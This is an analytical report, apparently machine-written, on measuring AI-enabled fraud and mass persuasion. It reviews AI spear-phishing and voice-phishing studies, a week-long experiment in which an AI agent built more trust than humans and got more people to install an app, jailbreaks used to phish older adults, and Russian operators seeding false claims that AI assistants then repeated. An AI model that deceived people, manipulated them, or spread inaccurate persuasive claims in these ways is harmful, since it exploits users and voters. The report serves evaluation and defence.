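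Getting someone's attention accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 that a conversation cost. Cheaper models could greatly reduce the cost of romance-baiting, where conversation is the main expense, but they would barely affect this campaign's budget. A more persuasive model would help, since doubling the effect halves the cost per supporter. Doubling any factor in the product doubles the result, so it is more useful to compare how far each factor could still rise. Exposure could in principle grow a hundredfold from 0.9%, while the lasting effect of 5 points could grow at most twentyfold, and only if the chatbot converted everyone who spoke to it.

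Before this research, sceptics had emphasised exposure. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of generative AI making misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal were overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they argue that personalisation achieves little because most people do not pay attention to the messages. They add that better text does not provide the infrastructure needed to target people, and that extra polish can make a message look less authentic. The blog post *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* makes a similar point about quantity, arguing that distribution was always the hard part and that AI only makes production cheaper. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, also described distribution as the main challenge for covert operators in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024).

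The 2024 elections went largely as sceptics had expected. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed them and found that the predicted outsized effects of generative AI had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it.

One reply to the argument about inattention is that people now start these conversations themselves. People often ignore a leaflet or an unwanted post, but they usually read the answer to a question they have just typed. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, and many more were likely to see AI summaries in search results. Pew's 8% in October suggests that fewer people actually did so, though the two surveys asked different groups different questions.

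Usage records also contain a good deal of political conversation. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of queries in his datasets were political (reported in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Most were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer were requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. One dataset came from Grok, a chatbot tied to the social network X, whose users may talk about politics more than most people do, so the upper figure is a poor guide to chatbots in general.

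The reply is convincing for a slanted assistant but much less so for the other two routes. A lobby's chatbot or a network of fake accounts gains no audience from ChatGPT's popularity, because neither controls what ChatGPT tells people. Both still face the problem the sceptics identified, which is reaching people. The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience, so the uncertainty is how far a slant could move people before somebody noticed it. An assessor should therefore focus mainly on estimating reach for campaign chatbots and fake accounts, and on measuring the size and direction of any slant for an assistant.

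### What influence operations have reached

An *influence operation* is an organised and usually concealed effort to change public opinion. AI companies now regularly publish accounts of operations that used their models. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contained six case studies of influence activity. OpenAI often rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means the activity stayed on one platform with no sign of wider spread, and Category 4 means it reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far material travelled, but not whether anyone believed it.

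| Exposed in 2026 | Operation | Reach, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Comments and articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites ran some articles; low Category 4 |
| February | Pro-Russian commentary for African audiences | One page had about 3,000 followers, and African news sites published articles by an apparently invented academic; low Category 4 |
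| February | Posts for accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Wide spread across social media, with no pickup by mainstream outlets; high Category 3 |
| June | A China-linked campaign against OpenAI itself | Most posts drew little or no engagement; Category 1 |
| August | A fake think tank that praised Russia's "sovereignty" | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; low Category 3 |

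The February cases come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which also includes something close to a natural experiment on exposure. A user in the Rybar case generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted six of them. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827, drew 57. OpenAI attributes most of this difference, a factor of more than 2,500, to the size of the following, though the tweets' wording also varied, so this isn't a clean test.

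The same report describes a much larger organisation with even fewer visible results. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet the anti-Takaichi videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had at most four views each, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

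Influence operations did better when they used an audience that someone else had built. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that an Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operation's own social media comments attracted little attention. A parallel Russian operation in Latin America produced fake leaked documents and audio scripts, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank that similarly tried to appear authoritative by filling its website with real scholarship. Of the 36 articles that investigators sampled, 34 were copies.

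A model can draft the article and the pitch to the editor, but an editor still has to accept the piece. OpenAI found that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex ones from before modern AI, though AI made some of the work easier. None of the operations in the table looks like the self-directing swarm that Schroeder and colleagues fear, since people gave the instructions and used a model for particular tasks.

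Two China-linked campaigns on American technology policy follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centres, which many real Americans were already angry about. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither this campaign nor its companion on tariffs appears to have been effective.

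This record supports the sceptics, but it includes only operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked an actor it had disrupted the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, so operators banned by one company may simply move to another. An operation with an audience of tens of millions would be difficult to hide, but one that shifted the views of a few thousand people in a close district might leave no public trace.

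### The 2026 midterms

American intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to people familiar with a classified assessment (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). The agencies did find that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. Before the 2026 midterms, officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan larger ones. In October, it was not clear that they were doing so (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The government had meanwhile scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). When fewer people are looking for interference, not finding any is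 weaker evidence of safety.

Assistants had a new role in this election. On the eve of polling, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots had recommended candidates to voters. Most audits focused on accuracy. Kevin Greene of Princeton, whose work Bode and Groome describe, found that chatbots were right about 92% to 95% of the time on practical questions such as when, where and how to vote. Those figures are useful to election officials but are little help in measuring slant, since an assistant can give the correct polling date and still describe one candidate more favourably than the other.

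In the most instructive case, a covert operation spread its claims through AI assistants that its operators did not control. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated claims from the video. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) links the video to Russia. By putting false material where the tools would find it, the operators gained the reach and credibility of products that people already trusted. This gives covert operators a way around the distribution problem that held back the earlier campaigns. To judge how much it matters, an assessor would need to know how many voters received those answers, how long the tools kept giving them, and how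 many of those voters believed them. Only Google and Microsoft could supply the first two figures.

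## Testing whether a model can deceive one person

Given the threat model, researchers still need to measure how well a model sustains a trust-building conversation compared with a human operator, and how much a copied voice raises the chance that an employee pays. Because they can't defraud people, they have to choose a harmless act to stand in for payment. They also have to choose who the target will be, how long contact will last, whom to compare the model with, and whether to use text, voice or video. These choices affect the result so much that two sound experiments can give click rates of 10% and 54% for AI-written emails.

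### Who is deceived

Volunteers can agree in advance to a study that withholds some details and learn the truth afterwards. Much of the evidence from volunteers concerns phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving up information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities. They told the recruits to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. Each person then received one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

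With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to attribute to chance. The tie between AI and human experts is much less certain, because groups this small could hide a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. People who expect marketing emails may also click more readily than they would at work. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) republishes the same click rates in a journal, so it does not test current models despite its later date.

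A follow-up with older adults, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), produced a much lower figure. Each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California received one to three AI-written emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails. The emails, models and recruitment all differed from those in the student study, so the results don't show that older people resist phishing better than students. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI did better than an ordinary scammer would have.

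It also cannot rank the models. Emails from Meta's model drew 8 clicks out of 91, while those from OpenAI's GPT drew none out of 33. But with no clicks in 33 attempts, GPT's true rate could be as high as about 9%, roughly the rate for Meta's model.

Employees are more realistic targets because they have not chosen to take part and the message arrives among their ordinary work. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. About 10% clicked on emails that AI models had personalised from public information, compared with about 4% for generic emails and 24% for emails that a human expert had personalised. The rates would probably be higher in an unprepared workforce, because the university had announced the training and told staff to delete anything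 suspicious.

The paper reports that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the personalised emails went only to staff who had public information available about them, while most generic emails went to staff who had none. In small control groups of staff who did have public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, so personalisation itself may have contributed less than the near-tripling suggests. The 10.0% click rate for AI personalisation is also a share of emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%.

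When another AI model plays the victim, no one can lose money, so a test can continue all the way to a pretend payment, and developers can repeat it cheaply before every release. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that Anthropic runs simulated romance scams before each launch and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of them. This is useful evidence of how likely the model is to go along with a scam, but it does not show how many people the model could deceive if it did. OpenAI's simulated payment test has a similar limit, because a simulated victim's decision to pay is evidence about people only if researchers have checked it against what people do.

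### What harmless act stands in for payment

An ethical test can't cause anyone a real loss, so researchers measure whether a model can get people to comply with a harmless request instead of handing over their savings. Compliance is only a proxy for payment, and some requests resemble payment much less than others.

| What the participant does | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
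| Judges whether a voice or face is real | Whether the imitation is convincing | Whether the person would do as it asks |
| Says whether they would comply | Which stories people find believable | Whether they would act as they say |
| Clicks a link | Whether a message overcomes initial suspicion | Everything that has to happen after the click |
| Reveals a made-up secret | Whether a live conversation can extract information | The reluctance to give away a real secret |
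| Installs a harmless app | Whether trust leads to action | The reluctance to part with money |

Stated intentions are the easiest data to collect. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated phishing messages they knew were simulated and chose what they would do with each one. The paper calls the choice to open the link "click intention" and notes that the study observed no actual clicking. This method is reasonable for comparing how believable different workplace details are, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

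Actual clicks are better evidence, but clicking is still an early step in a fraud. Heiding and Lermen call the twelve older adults who clicked "compromised", although they had only opened a web page. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Some people who click may therefore also go on to pay, but one interview is not enough to estimate how many.

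The missing step can be written as a simple product:

chance of payment = chance of the harmless act × chance that someone who does it would also pay

An ethical test of private individuals measures only the first factor. If the second factor is the same for the AI and the human, the ratio between their results still holds, which makes comparisons more reliable than absolute rates. But the second factor may well differ. Suppose a human persuades 18 people in 100 to install an app, and half of them would later pay. An AI persuades 46, but the additional 28 install it only to be polite, and just two of them would pay. The AI is about 2.5 times as effective on the proxy, yet it gains only 11 payments to the human's 9. The payment figures are invented because nobody has real ones.

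What participants know beforehand also affects the results. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested vishing, or phishing by voice, by having an AI system phone 240 people playing the part of a company secretary. Each participant took three calls, one of them malicious, and had fictitious secrets such as a password or a manager's direct number. Overall, 52% gave the malicious caller the secret. The rate was 77% among those told only to act professionally and 33% among those who had heard that callers had already tricked the company.

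Role-playing a secretary probably raises all these rates, since the password protects nothing. But all the participants were role-playing, so the fall from 77% to 33% is better evidence about the effect of warnings than either figure is about real offices. The fall also illustrates a trade-off for researchers, since describing a study of deception more openly makes it less like the deception they want to study.

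Tests of executive impersonation can get closer to an actual payment than tests of romance-baiting, because an employer can consent to risks to its own money. A company could let testers ask its accounts staff to transfer money between two of its own accounts. The request would go through the normal approval process, but no money would leave the company. The test could also measure the effect of payment checks like the one that reportedly saved the New York investment bank. Employees would still need protection from blame and humiliation, and their employer cannot waive that protection for them.

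### A week of conversation

Testing a model with a single email is quick and cheap, and carries little risk of emotional harm. But it cannot show whether the model can remember what someone said days earlier, stay in character and gradually win trust, as romance-baiting requires. Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews with scam insiders supplied much of the threat model, tested these abilities in a seven-day experiment in early 2025.

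The study began with 36 volunteers from the first author's university and connected networks. Four took part in a pilot and 10 withdrew from the main study, which left 22. The volunteers believed that the research was about how people form relationships online. Each exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. One partner was human, and the other was an AI agent that held its conversations mainly through Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic.

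At the end, participants rated each partner on established questionnaires about trust and connection. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg. Comparing each person's two scores gave *p* = 0.007 for overall trust, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 in 1,000 such experiments if the partners were equal. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and connection (*p* = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (*p* = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online settings (*p* = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those differences.

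On the seventh day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

Those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. Because everyone had both partners, only the people who installed just one of the two apps provide information about which partner was more effective. The published percentages don't show how many people installed both, so the uncertainty has to be calculated for each possible overlap.

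| People who complied with both | With the AI only | With the human only | Exact two-sided *p* | Rough 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 9 to 46 points |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 4 to 50 points |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 to 53 points |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | −4 to 59 points |

The first *p*-value can be checked by supposing that six people complied with only one partner. If each was equally likely to choose either, the chance that all six would choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The ranges use a cruder approximation, so some exclude zero even though the exact *p*-value is above 0.05. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher, but that holds at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The trust result is therefore better supported than the compliance result, although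 news reports gave the compliance result more prominence.

The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle game and the AI asking for help trying out a productivity app that its fictional character had supposedly worked on. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That concern is fair, but people may try a friend's own project as a favour when they wouldn't bother with a game. If the researchers had swapped the two requests for half the participants, they could have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request.

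The ten withdrawals could also have inflated the compliance rates. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to time commitment or lack of interest, and report no harm. But someone who loses interest in chatting with a stranger would also escape a romance scam. If all ten counted as refusing both requests, the rates would fall to about 31% and 13%.

Other features of the study affect how far its results apply to real victims. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think an app from one of them was safe. The daily minimum kept conversations going that might otherwise have ended. Gressel and colleagues argue that the real danger would be greater because university people are more digitally literate than typical victims. That is plausible, but the participants also had more reason than most people to trust a stranger, since a university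 had assigned them their partners.

According to Greenberg, only one participant concluded independently that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight and compare it to fraud victims recognising warning signs afterwards. Participants may also have noticed something odd but had no reason to suspect an AI. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that being able to identify an AI when asked does little to protect people who haven't been prompted to look for one.

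Anthropic responded that the study does not reflect its current safeguards and that the Claude model involved is no longer available. These points are relevant to whether a scammer could use Claude in the same way today, but they do not suggest that newer models would be worse at building trust, since models have become much more capable since early 2025. Gressel and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, but only on whether they would admit to being AI, so the effect of current models on people's trust over a week is still unmeasured.

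### Who the human comparison is

Whether a model outperforms humans depends heavily on how skilled those humans are. The human partners in the seven-day experiment came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. The paper acknowledges that they lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, although Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. The result therefore supports the claim that an AI built more trust than briefly trained staff, but it does not show that an AI outperforms an experienced scammer.

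The AI may have led partly because it was more attentive. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. A person who chats as part of a day's work may struggle to match that attention. This is still a real advantage in a threat model, because scam operators also divide their attention among many victims.

The choice of human comparison also helps explain why the two phishing experiments seem to disagree. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that AI matched human experts, while Czybik and colleagues found that a human expert drew more than twice as many clicks as AI. In the Heiding experiment, the experts wrote one email for the whole group of about 25 people, whereas the AI personalised each message. In the Czybik experiment, a senior security researcher spent five minutes looking up each target and two minutes writing to them. Czybik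 and colleagues also used weaker AI, running small models on their own machines partly to protect staff privacy. Neither experiment compared a leading model with individually written human emails.

Accounting for cost can reverse the ranking of human and AI writers. Czybik and colleagues report that experts spent seven minutes on each email and had a 24.2% click rate, which comes to about 29 minutes of expert labour per click. The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A gang with thousands of addresses would probably choose the AI even though its emails are less persuasive, so testers should give the human and the model comparable budgets, or at least report the cost of each success.

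Some studies don't compare the AI with a human. The calls by Figueiredo and colleagues show that an automated caller can extract information, but a human using the same stories might have extracted more or less, so the experiment doesn't measure how much AI adds to the fraud.

### Text, voice or video

Text is easy to record and repeat, and it suits tests of romance-baiting. Executive impersonation needs a caller who can answer questions without an awkward delay. Many studies of synthetic voices and video test only whether people recognise the fake.

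*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80% of trials, but correctly identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The first figure is more relevant to executive impersonation, because the clerk needs to believe that the voice is the managing director's. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers did not consciously distinguish fake videos from real ones, and measurements of their brain and eye responses did not show a difference either. Neither study shows whether a deceived person would approve a payment.

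In the largest recent study of scam calls, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked what they would do. They compared six voice systems with human voices, and 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives the highest rate as 36.1%, for a cloned voice presented as a sister in distress. Both rates count unsure participants as complying, and listening to a recording in a survey is very different from getting a sudden call from one's own sister.

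The caller's story mattered more than the technical quality of the voice. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive listeners found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the caller was a human or an AI. Listeners correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time, but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. Because they tended to suspect any caller of being an AI, a test that used only AI voices would have greatly overstated their ability to tell the difference.

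The same researchers estimate that scam calls by human operators would lose $27 an hour at American wages, while three of the AI systems would make $1 to $3 an hour. American wages are a poor benchmark for syndicates that use trafficked workers, and the AI systems' small profit could disappear if people complied less often than predicted. On these estimates, though, AI callers could be more profitable than people without being more persuasive.

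Live experiments with a familiar voice are much smaller. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) studied seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice and from the other's number. Participants found the calls highly persuasive, especially those about invented family emergencies. The study describes the experience well, but with 14 people and no comparison calls, it does not provide a success rate.

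It also changed the voice and the caller's number together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a study from before modern voice cloning, suggests that the number matters even on its own. In ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 university members who had no warning, a faked caller ID significantly increased the chance that people would reveal their Social Security number.

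With clients' permission, researchers at NCC Group used real-time voice cloning in security assessments of real organisations and got staff to reset passwords and change email addresses, according to TechNewsWorld. This shows that the attack can work on employees at work, but not how often it fails or whether a confident stranger with the same story would have done as well without voice cloning.

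None of these studies measures how much a cloned voice changes the chance of payment. An employer could measure this using the internal transfer described above. Testers would email the same request to accounts staff, then randomly assign them to receive no call, a follow-up call from a human actor, or a follow-up call in the executive's cloned voice, with that executive's consent. Both kinds of call would use the same story and caller ID. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds without the clone and two in a hundred succeed with it, the test would need more than 2,000 employees in each group to detect the difference reliably, so several large companies might have to take part.

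### What a credible test must report

- How researchers recruited the participants, what they told them beforehand, and how many withdrew or never saw the message.
- The exact act that counted as success, how often it occurred as a number of people as well as a percentage, and which later steps of the fraud the test left out.
- How long contact lasted, and whether participants had to keep replying.
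- Who the human comparison was, with their experience, time and pay, and whether they made the same request as the model.
- The range of uncertainty around the difference between the model and the human, including the overlap if the same people faced both.
- The model's version, the date of the test, whether its safeguards were active, and how much human help it had.
- The cost of each success for the model and for the human.
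- For voice or video, whether the exchange was live, whether participants knew the person being imitated, and what the caller ID displayed.

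## Testing how far a model can shift a population's beliefs

Unlike tests of fraud, tests of population-scale persuasion can measure the real outcome, a change in opinion, because researchers can shift a consenting person's view of, for example, a housing policy and explain the purpose afterwards. The main difficulty is that these tests need many participants, because a shift large enough to decide an election is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people's opinions.

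### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement, often from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to chat with a model that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which might chat with a model about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again immediately afterwards, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later.

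The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The control group shows how ratings would have changed anyway, for example because people answer a question differently the second time.

An effect of "five percentage points" can mean two things. If people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, it means the average rating rose by five. Everyone may have moved slightly, or one person in ten may have moved a long way. If researchers count supporters instead, it means five more people in every hundred back the policy. Only this second figure fits directly into the earlier formula for the number of people a campaign shifts.

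Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran experiments that set AI against competitive debaters. AI raised average agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

### Why small shifts need large samples

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

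*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the shift the test should detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings. The factor 15.7 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a two-point shift then takes 15.7 × 900 / 4, or about 3,530 people in each group. Asking for opinions beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because a person's first rating predicts much of the second. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained standard deviation falls to 30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18 points, and the study needs only about 1,270 people per group.

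| What the test should detect | Unexplained variation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A two-point shift in ratings, with opinions measured only afterwards | 30 | 3,530 |
| The same shift, with opinions measured before and after | 18 | 1,270 |
| The same shift at a follow-up that a third of participants skip | 18 | 1,910 |
| A one-point difference between two models, measured before and after | 18 | 5,090 |
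| A two-point rise in the share of supporters, measured only afterwards | 50 | 9,810 |

The 30 points and the correlation are assumptions, but they give results close to actual practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader, and their estimates of AI's lead have a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many participants, and every extra model, prompt or issue adds more. A developer testing for two-point effects across four models, two prompts and two issues would need sixteen groups and more than 20,000 participants, before counting controls. By a similar calculation, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the 46% and 18% compliance rates in the seven-day trust experiment. A persuasion test with groups of that size would reliably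 detect only shifts of 11 points or more. So a panel large enough for a fraud test may be of little use for measuring population-scale persuasion.

### Candidates, advertisements and skilled humans

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a model could change people's preferences between candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual, and to adapt its case to each person's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

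David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the American conversations moved people by "a couple of percentage points" towards the model's candidate. He considers this modest, but much more than he would expect from a campaign video. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and largest among the 500 people who discussed psychedelics. This is probably because most Americans had firm opinions of Trump by 2024, while fewer people in Massachusetts had settled views on psychedelics. If so, a test that uses only obscure policies will overstate how far a model could shift opinion in a presidential race.

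Rand's comparison with advertising relies on earlier studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made the comparison within one experiment. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, some chatted with one of four models, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised support by 13.5 points and the models by 20.3.

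The same comparison failed for the minimum wage because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from their previous study, adjusted it for differences between the two samples, and got 5.9 points for the advertisement compared with 13.6 for the models. This is weaker evidence than the immigration result because participants were not randomly assigned to see the advertisement or talk to a model.

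A second experiment in November 2025 brought the project's totals to 19,145 participants and seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. On the minimum wage, Claude led Grok by 6 points, too large a difference to attribute to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini were less than a point apart on the same issue, so their order means little.

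These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who found chatbots and advertisements about equally persuasive with two earlier Claude models. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to better models. They may be right, but they also used different instructions, and the typical chatbot now wrote 614 words or more in a conversation, compared with fewer than 300 before. The chatbot also took much more of the participant's time. If the typical seven-turn conversation lasted about nine minutes, as conversations of that length did in other experiments, the chatbot took at least nine times as long as the advertisement to achieve one and a half times the effect. A campaign that has to pay for attention might still prefer the video advertisement.

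Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with live human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. They then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. After coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 (using a slightly different estimate), but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. These experiments ended in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

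### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the widest range of possible causes of persuasion. In experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, they varied the models' size, training and instructions, and what the models knew about the participant.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power used in initial training | 1.59 |
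| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| The same method with developers' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Training on examples of successful conversations | 0.26, which may be chance |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
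| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. But among models that companies had further trained in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

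The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's beliefs. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign without access to a leading model could therefore come close to matching its persuasiveness, if it could get enough conversations to train the predictor.

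Personalisation added less than one point in every version the researchers tried. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more factual claims. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, but about 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared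 with 16% on average.

A model that has to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. But training on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not fixed.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the role of information more directly by limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, to match the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters. This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the limits changed message length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

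Chen, Kalla and Le, however, found no overall benefit from the information prompt used in the 707-issue experiments. With GPT-4.1 it cut the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, and its gains with the other three models in that experiment were small enough to be chance. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models under plain instructions and the least persuasive under the information prompt, so an evaluator who tried only one prompt could have ranked it first or last. To measure capability, evaluators need to try several prompts on each model and report the best result.

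### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Some weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | Just under 40% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first figure comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The first three rows agree impressively well given their different countries, models and subjects, though the exact share of the change that persisted depends on the question. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the change they measured on an index of three related questions persisted.

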